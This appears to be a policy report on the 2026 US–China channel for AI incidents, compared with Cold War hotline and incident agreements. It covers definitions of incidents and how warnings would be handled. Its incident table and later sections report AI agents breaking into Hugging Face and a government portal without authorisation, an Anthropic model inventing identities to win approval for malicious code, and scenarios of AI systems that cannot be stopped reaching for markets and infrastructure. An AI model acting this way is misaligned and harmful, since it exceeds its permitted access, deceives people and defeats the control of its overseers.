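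They also favour unofficial talks, such as the meetings of retired American and Chinese generals formerly called the Sanya Dialogue. They have some personal interest in this proposal, since both worked at the U.S. Institute of Peace, which supported such exchanges before it closed. Still, the events of 2020 support their view.

Christian Ruhl, who has argued for an AI incidents hotline, proposes a more direct technical response to the problem of authority. He recommends a text channel on which an officer could acknowledge a message without formally replying. The officer would not have to make a commitment or improvise in conversation, and the Americans would at least know that the message had arrived. This would help when Chinese officials are waiting for instructions, but not when leaders have decided that silence is useful. The 2016 drone incident also shows how little an acknowledgement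 can achieve on its own.

Some Chinese commentators publicly support crisis channels. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, argued in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that unintended incidents between the two militaries could have wider consequences, and that both sides should keep improving their rules, risk-management talks and hotlines. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, said that working-level military talks and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable than leaders' personal diplomacy alone, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both men spoke while the Chinese government was publicly promoting such talks, so their comments show that supporting crisis channels is acceptable in China, but not whether that support would survive a dispute over Taiwan.

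### From the restored talks to the 2026 memorandum

Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, fifteen months after the cancellations. The two countries' most senior officers spoke that December, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. In November 2024 China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin at a regional gathering in Laos, which Beijing blamed on US policy toward Taiwan. This was the first breakdown in the talks for a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

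In the autumn of 2025, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia and promised new channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual. They have found that China tends to suspend contact during a crisis and negotiate about crisis communication afterwards, because the negotiations help to repair relations.

The latest negotiations fit that pattern less well, because no single military crisis came just before them. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were already discussing better channels by 20 September 2026. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel. The militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent*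 (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details, so it is not clear whether the memorandum would create a new line, set rules for answering an existing one or only promise more meetings.

US and Chinese officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, as part of a working group the two countries created in 2020. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they considered additional channels and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. Washington calls the group's meetings annual, but the Chinese defence ministry said this was the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

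As of 5 December 2026, there was no public evidence that the two governments had signed the memorandum. They were still negotiating in mid-November and hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian magazine Profile. The delay this time reportedly came from disagreements within the Trump administration.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November and also held a summit with Vladimir Putin. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) describes agreements on energy and nuclear risks. At the three-way summit, Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, which he said would reduce misjudgements. From 18 to 20 November, American and Chinese officers held their yearly maritime meeting in Shanghai, where they reviewed the 2014 encounter rules and discussed topics for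 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, listed that autumn's military contacts in detail, including a conference in Canada, but did not mention a signature, which it would have had every reason to report.

The delay is not yet long by historical standards. By 5 December, 70 days had passed since the United States and China announced their intention to sign, while the United States and the Soviet Union took 76 days to sign the 1963 hotline memorandum after Moscow accepted the idea. But Washington and Beijing had already had six years to prepare, because their working group on crisis communications first met in October 2020.

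## The US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in 2026

Late on 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. American officials had proposed it to Chinese officials five days earlier. Beijing confirmed the agreement the next day, in a statement that also promised a military memorandum on crisis communication. By 5 December, neither government had said publicly that the channel was working, or specified who would answer it or which events it was for.

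### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at Woodside, California, the previous November. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

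In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. It did not require either side to share information, and neither could check whether the other was keeping it.

In the spring of 2026, a new American model, Anthropic's Mythos, made the subject more urgent because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The US Treasury began working with the country's 11 largest banks to fix vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI. The threat to banks may help explain why Bessent led the American side of the AI talks. He was also already negotiating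 with China about trade.

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* According to Karson and Koh, Bessent said the two countries would start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, probably within four to eight weeks.

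Specialists were cautious about these plans. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University collection of expert comments, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their growing competition over technology.

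Bessent's estimate was too optimistic. In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, four months after the summit. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments had apparently still not agreed on such terms more than two years after the Geneva talks.

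The Trump administration had also recently pressed Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. It could act quickly because Anthropic was an American company, but if the models had been Chinese, it would have needed someone to contact in Beijing.

Bessent also said in May that he doubted the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. He wanted to write American best practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". Hu Bo of Peking University has argued almost the reverse about military talks, saying that China cannot negotiate with the United States as the weaker side. If both men were right, the two governments would rarely want to talk at the same time. They still reached an agreement in September, probably because it required little of either government.

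### Five days in September

Bessent put the American proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. The Americans wanted an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the two trade teams' exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", though diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed.

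The proposal was much narrower than the protocol Bessent had described in May. Keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists would require both governments to control what their companies release, and many Chinese companies publish models for anyone to download. A warning line does not require those controls. The plan for a Moscow–Washington link had narrowed in a similar way.

The two sides also kept American restrictions on chip exports out of the talks. China wants the advanced chips, and the United States withholds them partly to stay ahead in AI, so they could not have settled that dispute in a week. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that Washington had already played down the chip issue at the May summit. Keeping the issues separate helped in September, but either government can end that separation, and China has suspended military talks over unrelated disputes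 before.

Public pressure was also growing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that regulation would require cooperation with China, although he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power.

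At first both governments treated these warnings as a trick. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. This mutual suspicion would have made an agreement to slow AI development very difficult, but it was less of an obstacle to a warning line, which doesn't require either country to slow down.

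Xi's visit, from 23 to 25 September, gave the negotiators a deadline. But the five days cover only the time China took to accept the idea. In 1963, the US and Soviet governments took another 76 days to sign a detailed text after Moscow accepted the idea of a link. Washington and Beijing have published no such text for AI, so the comparable period had not ended by 5 December, 71 days after the White House announcement.

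### The American and Chinese texts

The two governments issued separate statements, each with three sentences on AI. The American statement is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes on AI. The Chinese statement appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

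| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
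| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The US and Chinese statements are so similar, apart from the name of the technology, that officials probably drafted them together. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

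This may be harmless, since the White House uses the new term for the whole technology. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. An official who read the American text that way could think the channel excludes faults in ordinary systems. A detailed agreement would need to rule out that reading.

The leaders' remarks differ more than the official texts. Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Governments can discuss misuse comfortably because someone else is usually responsible. Bessent later said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Those warnings could include an embarrassing failure at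 a leading American or Chinese laboratory. Neither official text makes clear whether the channel is for misuse, incidents involving a country's own models, or both.

Washington also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". His objection allows a channel between two governments but could rule out an international body that collected or verified warnings.

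### From the announcement to the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the new dialogue. He wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions, urging his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, he said the two countries were still establishing the channel.

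Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The agreement was at least a change of tone for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But he gave no details of the guardrails. He said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest, without going into what it meant. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China.

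Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A spoken commitment is particularly hard to apply when the two sides might disagree about what it covers. For example, one side could say that a human is involved if an officer has two seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system.

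The November exchange on AI may have taken place as part of the summit, or separately and in private. Neither government has published a record of a dedicated meeting or announced a test message, telephone number or office for the channel. The channel could exist in some basic form, such as a pair of officials who know how to reach each other, but nothing public shows that it works. The G20 summit, which the United States was due to host in Miami in December, would be another opportunity to announce progress.

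### Who answers, and what follows a warning

Because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated the channel, the US Treasury could end up running the American end. The Treasury has contacts at banks, which would help after an AI attack on the financial system, but it would be poorly suited to receiving an urgent overnight message about a drone. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already has officers on duty around the clock, but they would need technical specialists to judge a warning about AI.

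China faces a similar choice. Bessent's main counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, handles trade, while other parts of the government handle diplomacy, cybersecurity and the armed forces. The officials who answer the channel will be unable to act on a warning unless they can quickly reach both the engineers who understand the AI system and the leaders who can authorise a reply.

The two countries have also not decided what each must report. When the agreement was announced, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give. In November, EconoTimes found no public explanation of what happens after an alert.

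The lack of rules about replies could cause trouble even if both governments act in good faith. If Beijing warned that criminals had stolen a Chinese model that is good at hacking, Washington would want to know which software the model can attack, so that American companies could repair it. Beijing might fear that American intelligence agencies would use the same information to attack unrepaired Chinese computers. A government warned about a software flaw found by an AI system might learn how to exploit that flaw, whereas a warning about a damaged warhead under the 1971 accidents agreement did not teach the receiver how to damage another one.

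The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to limit the first message to what the receiver needs for its immediate safety, such as the type of system at risk. Technical details could follow after the sender had repaired its own computers. But the receiver would remain exposed during that delay, so officials would have to decide in advance how long the sender could wait.

### What counts as an AI incident

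Unlike a missile launch, an AI incident may have no clear time, place or visible sign. An agent can copy data for weeks before anyone notices, and engineers may then need more time to learn whether the cause was a fault, a thief or a badly written instruction. A duty to report "immediately" would therefore have to specify whether it begins when the event happens, when a company suspects it or when the government confirms it.

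In both countries, private companies run many of the systems involved and will often learn of a problem first. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, large AI developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A warning that depended on the 15-day deadline could easily reach Beijing after the danger had passed, so a bilateral agreement would need faster domestic reporting.

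The American proposal, as Stan describes it, used national security as the threshold for reporting an incident. This lets each government use its judgement but, as in the 1971 agreement, the side with the embarrassing information decides whether to report it.

More precise tests produce very different lists of incidents. The table applies three possible tests to incidents from 2026. The first incident comes from earlier reporting by Chan and colleagues, the second and third from ChinaTechNews, and the last from the Washington Examiner.

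| Incident | Did it cause death or injury? | Did AI enter a foreign government's system? | Could Washington or Beijing mistake it for an attack by the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Apparently not | No | Possibly, if they had reached Chinese companies' files |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal | Apparently not | Yes | Unlikely, as neither government was the victim |
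| An Anthropic model invented identities to get people to approve malicious code | Apparently not | Apparently not | Only if the people or code had links to China |
| Washington had two Anthropic models disabled after a hack linked to China | Apparently not | Not publicly known | Yes, if Beijing had not ordered the hack |

A test based on death or injury is the easiest to apply, but it would exclude all four incidents, including the clearest signs of worse to come. A test based on unauthorised access would cover the Australian case but miss the Hugging Face break-in, which was arguably a more serious failure of control. This test could also produce many reports if AI agents became common and often entered the wrong systems.

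The test of whether the other government could mistake the incident for an attack is closest to the purpose of the older risk-reduction agreements. But the sender has to guess what its rival can see and how the rival will interpret it. The test would also exclude a dangerous AI system that neither government had noticed or blamed on the other, even if the system threatened both.

No single test is likely to be enough. The 1971 agreement combined a narrow duty to report the most dangerous accidents with permission to send information about lesser ones. An AI agreement could likewise require warnings about systems that people cannot stop, or that have entered the other country's critical infrastructure, and leave smaller events to voluntary reports. The required list would be short enough for both governments to accept, and they could add to it once officials learned what the other side found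 useful.

### Borrowing from the Cold War agreements

Christian Ruhl's proposal for an AI hotline, published on Lawfare, includes two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm, and the US military wants the Chinese armed forces to know that the system's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced AI system at a civilian laboratory in a third country is gathering resources on the world's stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to respond together.

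In the first scenario, a warning about one malfunctioning drone would be fairly believable, for the reason CIA analysts gave in 1961 about a single stray missile, but a warning about a whole swarm would be harder to believe. The second scenario is politically easier for the sender, which has no failure of its own to admit, but much harder in practice. Even if a message arrived within minutes, the two governments would still have to persuade a third country to shut down a system whose owner might deny that anything was wrong.

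Ruhl thinks the hotline could be a new line or build on existing crisis channels. One of these, the Defense Telephone Link, would suit his military scenario better than his civilian one, since defence ministries do not run stock exchanges or AI companies. A call on it reportedly requires 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless in either scenario unless the two militaries had a faster procedure for emergencies.

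Ruhl also looks to the 1971 accidents agreement, because a line alone does not oblige anyone to use it. Some of the agreement's articles adapt to AI better than others. The simplest to adapt is the duty to report an accidental nuclear incident, which could become a duty to report an AI system that its operators cannot stop and to make every effort to shut it down. Both governments would want the system stopped, and the government that reported it would lose little except its reputation.

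The duty to report unidentified objects on missile warning systems would be harder to adapt to AI. An equivalent might oblige a government to ask about an unexplained intrusion, apparently by an autonomous agent from the other country. But asking would reveal that the government had detected the intrusion, and perhaps how, and intelligence agencies sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly. Still, Washington and Moscow agreed in 2013 to send such questions through their nuclear warning centres, so such a channel is possible.

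Advance notice is the least promising part. A missile test is visible to the other side anyway, so a government gives away little by announcing it. Notice of a large AI training run would reveal what a company was building before a rival could find out any other way. The governments might accept notices about the use of autonomous weapons near each other's forces, since the other side would soon see the weapons anyway.

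That narrower subject is close to a proposal by the American defence specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre in *AI and International Stability* (2021) for an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 naval rules. The agreement would help militaries understand how autonomous ships and aircraft might behave near one another, and give them a way to discuss encounters that went wrong.

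If an American drone boat turned sharply towards a Chinese patrol ship, the ship's captain would have no crew aboard the boat to ask about the turn, and might not know whether it was a programmed response to traffic or an officer's decision. Under agreed rules, the boat would keep a minimum distance and send a standard signal to show that no human was steering. If the boat broke the rules, Chinese officers could complain through the navies' channel.

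Such complaints would be more effective with software in one respect, because engineers can correct a fault in every drone that runs the same program, whereas a navy in the 1970s could correct only the captain who had behaved dangerously. But the next update might change the drones' behaviour again, and neither navy would want to show the other its code. The agreement also would not cover a stolen civilian model or an agent loose on the internet, so it would be a useful addition to the AI incident channel but could not replace it.

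### A standing dialogue

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have proposed designs that also cover civilian incidents. Karson and Koh recommend a "lightweight, but formalized" arrangement for notifications and information sharing, which they consider relatively achievable. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describe a larger structure that would include such an arrangement.

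In their dialogue, officials would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, agree on notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review what had happened. Each government would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, with smaller groups for technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The two countries would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels would continue to handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

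Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese militaries. They think the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks only partly support this, because they stopped between 2022 and 2024. An AI dialogue with the same format could also stop, so the warning line should be able to operate even when no meetings are being held.

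In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Under the proposed dialogue, the United States would probably have had no urgent reason to warn China, but American officials could still have described the case at the next regular meeting, since a similar agent might try to access a Chinese website next.

Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese city's health service, and engineers there noticed somebody working through the site's defences from computers rented by an American company and suspected American intelligence. If the two governments had already finished the first task, their definitions would determine whether an AI agent's entry into a government system was a reportable incident, even if nobody had ordered it and it had done no visible damage.

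OpenAI would have to discover the intrusion and tell the American contact office. The office would then send its Chinese counterpart a short notice with the time, the portal's address, the company responsible and whether the agent was still running. The Chinese office would acknowledge the notice and pass it to the engineers, who could compare the times with their own records. If the agent was still running, the most useful detail might be the name of an OpenAI engineer who could switch it off.

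The Chinese government would have good reason to be suspicious, because a spy agency caught breaking into a foreign network could blame a runaway AI agent. A notice that arrived before China complained would be more believable than one that arrived afterwards. OpenAI's technical records would also help if they showed the agent's instructions, but the company might resist sharing them and China might suspect forgery.

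If American officials had already used the routine exchanges to tell China about the Australian case and others like it, Chinese specialists would know that agents sometimes did this and what traces they left. They could then compare the new intrusion with the earlier ones without relying entirely on the American explanation. At the later review, they could ask what OpenAI had changed to prevent a repeat, and check whether the same kind of agent appeared on their networks again.

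## Which agreements were fast, and why

Most risk-reduction agreements took years, although the 1963 hotline has given them a reputation for speed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line opened ten weeks later. For the seven American–Soviet and American–Russian arrangements in the table below, the median time from first formal proposal to working arrangement was about three years, and one of the seven never worked.

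### Every case on one clock

Times are in months unless the table gives another unit. A dagger marks an entry that depends heavily on where the clock starts.

| Agreement | Trigger event | First formal proposal | Waiting time | Negotiating time | Set-up time | Total from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | December 1962† | 3¾† | 2½ | 2⅓ | 8½† |
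| Accidents agreement | None | April 1970 | Unclear | Up to 17 | None needed | 17 |
| Hotline satellites | None | December 1970† | Unclear | Up to 9½ | 75 | About 85† |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Collisions, May 1967 | April 1968 | 31 | 18½ | Up to 12 | Up to 61 |
| Hotline facsimile | None | May 1983 | 3 | 11 | 18–30 | 32–44 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | None | November 1985† | At least 11† | 11 | 6½ | 28½† |
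| Shared warning centre | Russian false alarm, January 1995† | September 1998† | None recorded | 21 | Never finished | Never |
| US–China leaders' line | Taiwan crisis, March 1996 | Unknown | Unknown | 6 | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–China maritime talks | Naval encounter, October 1994 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defense Telephone Link | None clear | Early 2000s | Unclear | Several years at most | Unknown | Unknown |
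| US–China encounter rules | None clear | 2013 | Unclear | 1–2 years at most | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI incident channel | None clear | September 2026† | 5 days† | Over 2 so far | – | – |

The hotline's total rises from 8½ months to 16½ if counted from April 1962, when Washington first included the idea in a disarmament plan. The change is larger for the risk reduction centres. President Reagan raised them with Mikhail Gorbachev in November 1985, but the idea grew out of an amendment by Senator Sam Nunn that the Senate had accepted in May 1982, 64 months before the agreement was signed. The naval agreement took 49 months from proposal to signature.

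The time given for the satellites starts when American officials decided what to propose, because the date of the proposal itself is unclear. The American and Russian presidents announced the shared warning centre together, so there is no recorded wait for an answer. The five days given for the AI channel do not include the earlier talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024.

### The wait for a yes

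Much of the delay came before negotiations began. Moscow took 114 days to accept the hotline, 60 percent of the time between the December proposal and the signature. The wait for the naval agreement took up almost the same share but lasted 31 months. For the risk-reduction centres, the wait took up half of the time after Reagan's proposal. Measured from Nunn's amendment, the process took 64 months, 53 of which were spent on debate within Washington and waiting for formal talks.

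The facsimile upgrade is an exception because talks opened about three months after Reagan proposed it. Both governments already used the hotline, so they only had to agree to improve it.

Once talks began, negotiators spent little time together. The naval delegations met for 18 days over a year and a half. The talks on the centres took six days, including the informal meetings. Officials needed some of the gaps between sessions to study new questions, such as encounters between aircraft. But negotiators could probably have finished either text in a few weeks of continuous work if both governments had been in a hurry.

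Set-up times varied far more than negotiating times, ranging from 71 days for the hotline to more than six years for the satellites. The two quickest arrangements, the hotline and the centres, used existing equipment in each government's own capital. The shared warning centre needed a joint site in Moscow, and the two governments never agreed on the terms.

Negotiations did not get faster with practice. The first hotline took 2½ months to negotiate, the centres took 11 months and the shared warning centre took 21 months. The later agreements were more complicated, which may have cancelled out any benefit from experience.

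### What the failed centre had in common with the others

People have offered at least seven reasons why some of these agreements came quickly. The next table shows whether each reason holds in the five main American–Soviet and American–Russian cases. "Specialists" means people who did the work the agreement covered, such as naval officers.

| Proposed cause | Hotline | Accidents agreement | Naval agreement | Risk reduction centres | Shared warning centre |
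|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fright | Yes | No | Weak | No | Weak |
| Draft already written | Yes | None known | None known | Yes | Yes, and a trial |
| Narrow subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No limits on forces, no inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists as negotiators | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Summit as deadline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
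| *Months from proposal to working* | *8½* | *17* | *Up to 61* | *28½* | *Never* |

All five were executive agreements that covered a narrow subject, set no force limits, and required no inspections. These shared features cannot explain why the hotline took months and the naval agreement took years, but they may explain why the two governments could reach such agreements at all.

The SALT talks provide the best evidence that an agreement's subject affected how quickly it was reached. The same American and Soviet delegations worked on nuclear accidents and missile limits in the same years, under the same leaders. Their governments signed the accidents agreement in September 1971 but did not settle the missile limits until May 1972. Relations between the two countries cannot explain that difference, so the subject probably does.

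Inspection seems to have been a serious obstacle even when a proposal did not limit weapons. According to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study for the research organisation CNA, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies" on 21 July 1955. American and Soviet aircraft would have flown over each other's territory to check that neither side was preparing for war. Moscow definitively rejected the idea two weeks later.

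The test ban talks had a similar problem when they stalled over inspections, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had helped develop a more limited ban that needed no inspectors on foreign soil. According to Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts*, this work became the basis of the treaty the two governments reached in August 1963, about two months after they signed the hotline memorandum.

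The shared warning centre had no inspectors either, but it had some of the drawbacks of inspection. Russia would have had to share some of its warning data and let Americans work in Moscow. A proposal can therefore fit the usual description of an easy agreement and still require a military to reveal something it wants to keep secret.

Using an executive agreement instead of a treaty saves time only after signature, and most of the delays came before that. It also doesn't prevent delays in other countries' legislatures, as the dispute over American contractors in Moscow showed.

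Informality can also make an arrangement fragile. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. Seven months later, after a rush of final tests, the three countries began a moratorium. It held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell blames its collapse on uncertainty about how to verify a permanent ban, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over public opinion.

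### Drafts, specialists and summits

Preparation helps once both governments want an agreement, but it does not make them want one. Earlier proposals from both governments almost certainly saved the hotline's negotiators time. Preparation for the shared warning centre went beyond a draft, since officers from both countries had already tried out a temporary version. But Nunn and Senator John Warner's working group had a plan for crisis centres nearly four years before the agreement to create them, and the Pentagon's opposition kept the plan from speeding anything up at first.

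Specialists probably did more to make the naval agreement last than to speed it up. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes part of the agreement's success to the fact that naval officers managed it instead of career diplomats. But the negotiations took 18½ months, whereas disarmament diplomats settled the hotline in 76 days. Specialists could do even less to speed up the shared warning centre, because the obstacles were legal and financial.

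A summit can hurry a negotiation that is almost finished. The second round of naval talks opened on 17 May 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the two navies' leaders signed the agreement eight days later at the Moscow summit. But officials may also hold back a decision until the next high-level meeting. Such waiting probably delayed the agreement on risk reduction centres twice, once before the formal talks and again before the signature.

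A summit also gives negotiators a reason to put off hard questions. Presidents Clinton and Putin did so with the shared warning centre, and the United States and China announced the AI incident channel during a state visit without publishing detailed terms. So a summit makes a signature or an announcement more likely, but not necessarily a working arrangement.

### Frights that led nowhere

A shared fright is the only cause in the table that clearly sets the hotline apart from the other four cases. Allison (2022) reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that President Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and one in two. *Crises as Catalysts* argues that moments of greatest nuclear danger have led to important steps in arms control.

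The crisis also made cooperation harder. It left deep mistrust, and progress on nuclear arms control was almost impossible for the next eight months, according to Defence Hub's *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*. In November 1962 Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the discovery of the missiles had been "a deep and dangerous shock".

The hotline went ahead during those eight months, so the freeze was not complete. Both accounts can be right if the crisis made the two leaders both more afraid of war and more suspicious of each other. Leaders in that mood could agree on a hotline because installing one required little trust.

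Many other scares did not quickly lead to an agreement. They include the bomber crashes of 1966 and 1968, the naval collisions of 1967, the American false alarm of 1979, the crises of 1983 and the Russian false alarm of 1995. When President Clinton announced the plan to share warning data in 1998, he said it was meant to avert "nuclear war by mistake", Fox News reported. His announcement came more than three and a half years after the Russian alarm.

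Perhaps these events failed to produce agreements because only one side was frightened. The Americans were alarmed in 1979, the Soviets feared a NATO exercise in 1983, and the Russians were alarmed in 1995. But in October 1962, both leaders were afraid at the same time and knew it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only one case in which shared fear was followed by an agreement, and such patterns are easy to find once the outcomes are known.

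Writers also choose trigger events with hindsight. The reference article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that collisions in April 1970 and October 1971 made the need for action obvious. But both governments had agreed to talk by November 1970, so the second collision cannot be why either agreed to negotiate.

Fear may not have been the main motive for the 1972 agreement. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, which gives a Chinese perspective on the agreement, uses American records to argue that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. On this view, the agreement changed how the two governments competed without easing the tension between them.

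### Why the American–Chinese incidents had less effect

*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) compares the American–Soviet incidents with three sets of American–Chinese incidents between 2001 and 2009. The best known is the collision near Hainan in April 2001, after which the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the American survey ship USNS *Impeccable*, and a crewman on a trawler apparently tried to snag its towed sonar with a grappling hook.

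Redden and Saunders give three reasons for the 1972 agreement. The American and Soviet governments both worried that an incident could escalate, their surveillance operations were becoming more alike, and relations were improving. Redden and Saunders did not think these conditions were strong enough between the United States and China in 2012 to produce mutual restraint. Chinese leaders tended to regard the risk of escalation as limited and manageable. They also objected to American surveillance near their coast and used harassment to discourage it, so a frightening encounter could serve their purpose.

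They thought the situation might change over the next 10 to 15 years as China's navy and overseas interests grew. China and the United States announced encounter rules only two years later, but this does not really contradict their view. The National Interest's *MOUs* notes that the memorandum reinforced rules both countries had already accepted and required no change in American operations. The two governments could sign it without first agreeing to behave differently, and dangerous encounters continued.

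### What governments learn from a crisis

A fright can also change policy slowly, by changing what leaders believe. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) looked for such learning in five parts of the nuclear relationship: the weapons' destructive power, control over them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the forces. He found more learning in some than in others. He also argued that learning and "regimes" (the rules and expectations that guide states on a particular subject) influenced each other.

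This helps to explain why the two superpowers could agree about accidents while they were still competing over missiles. They could develop rules for parts of their rivalry without having a general set of rules for all of it. An early agreement may also help produce a later one. The 1987 agreement on the centres, for example, built on the agreements of 1971 and 1972 and reaffirmed them in its preamble.

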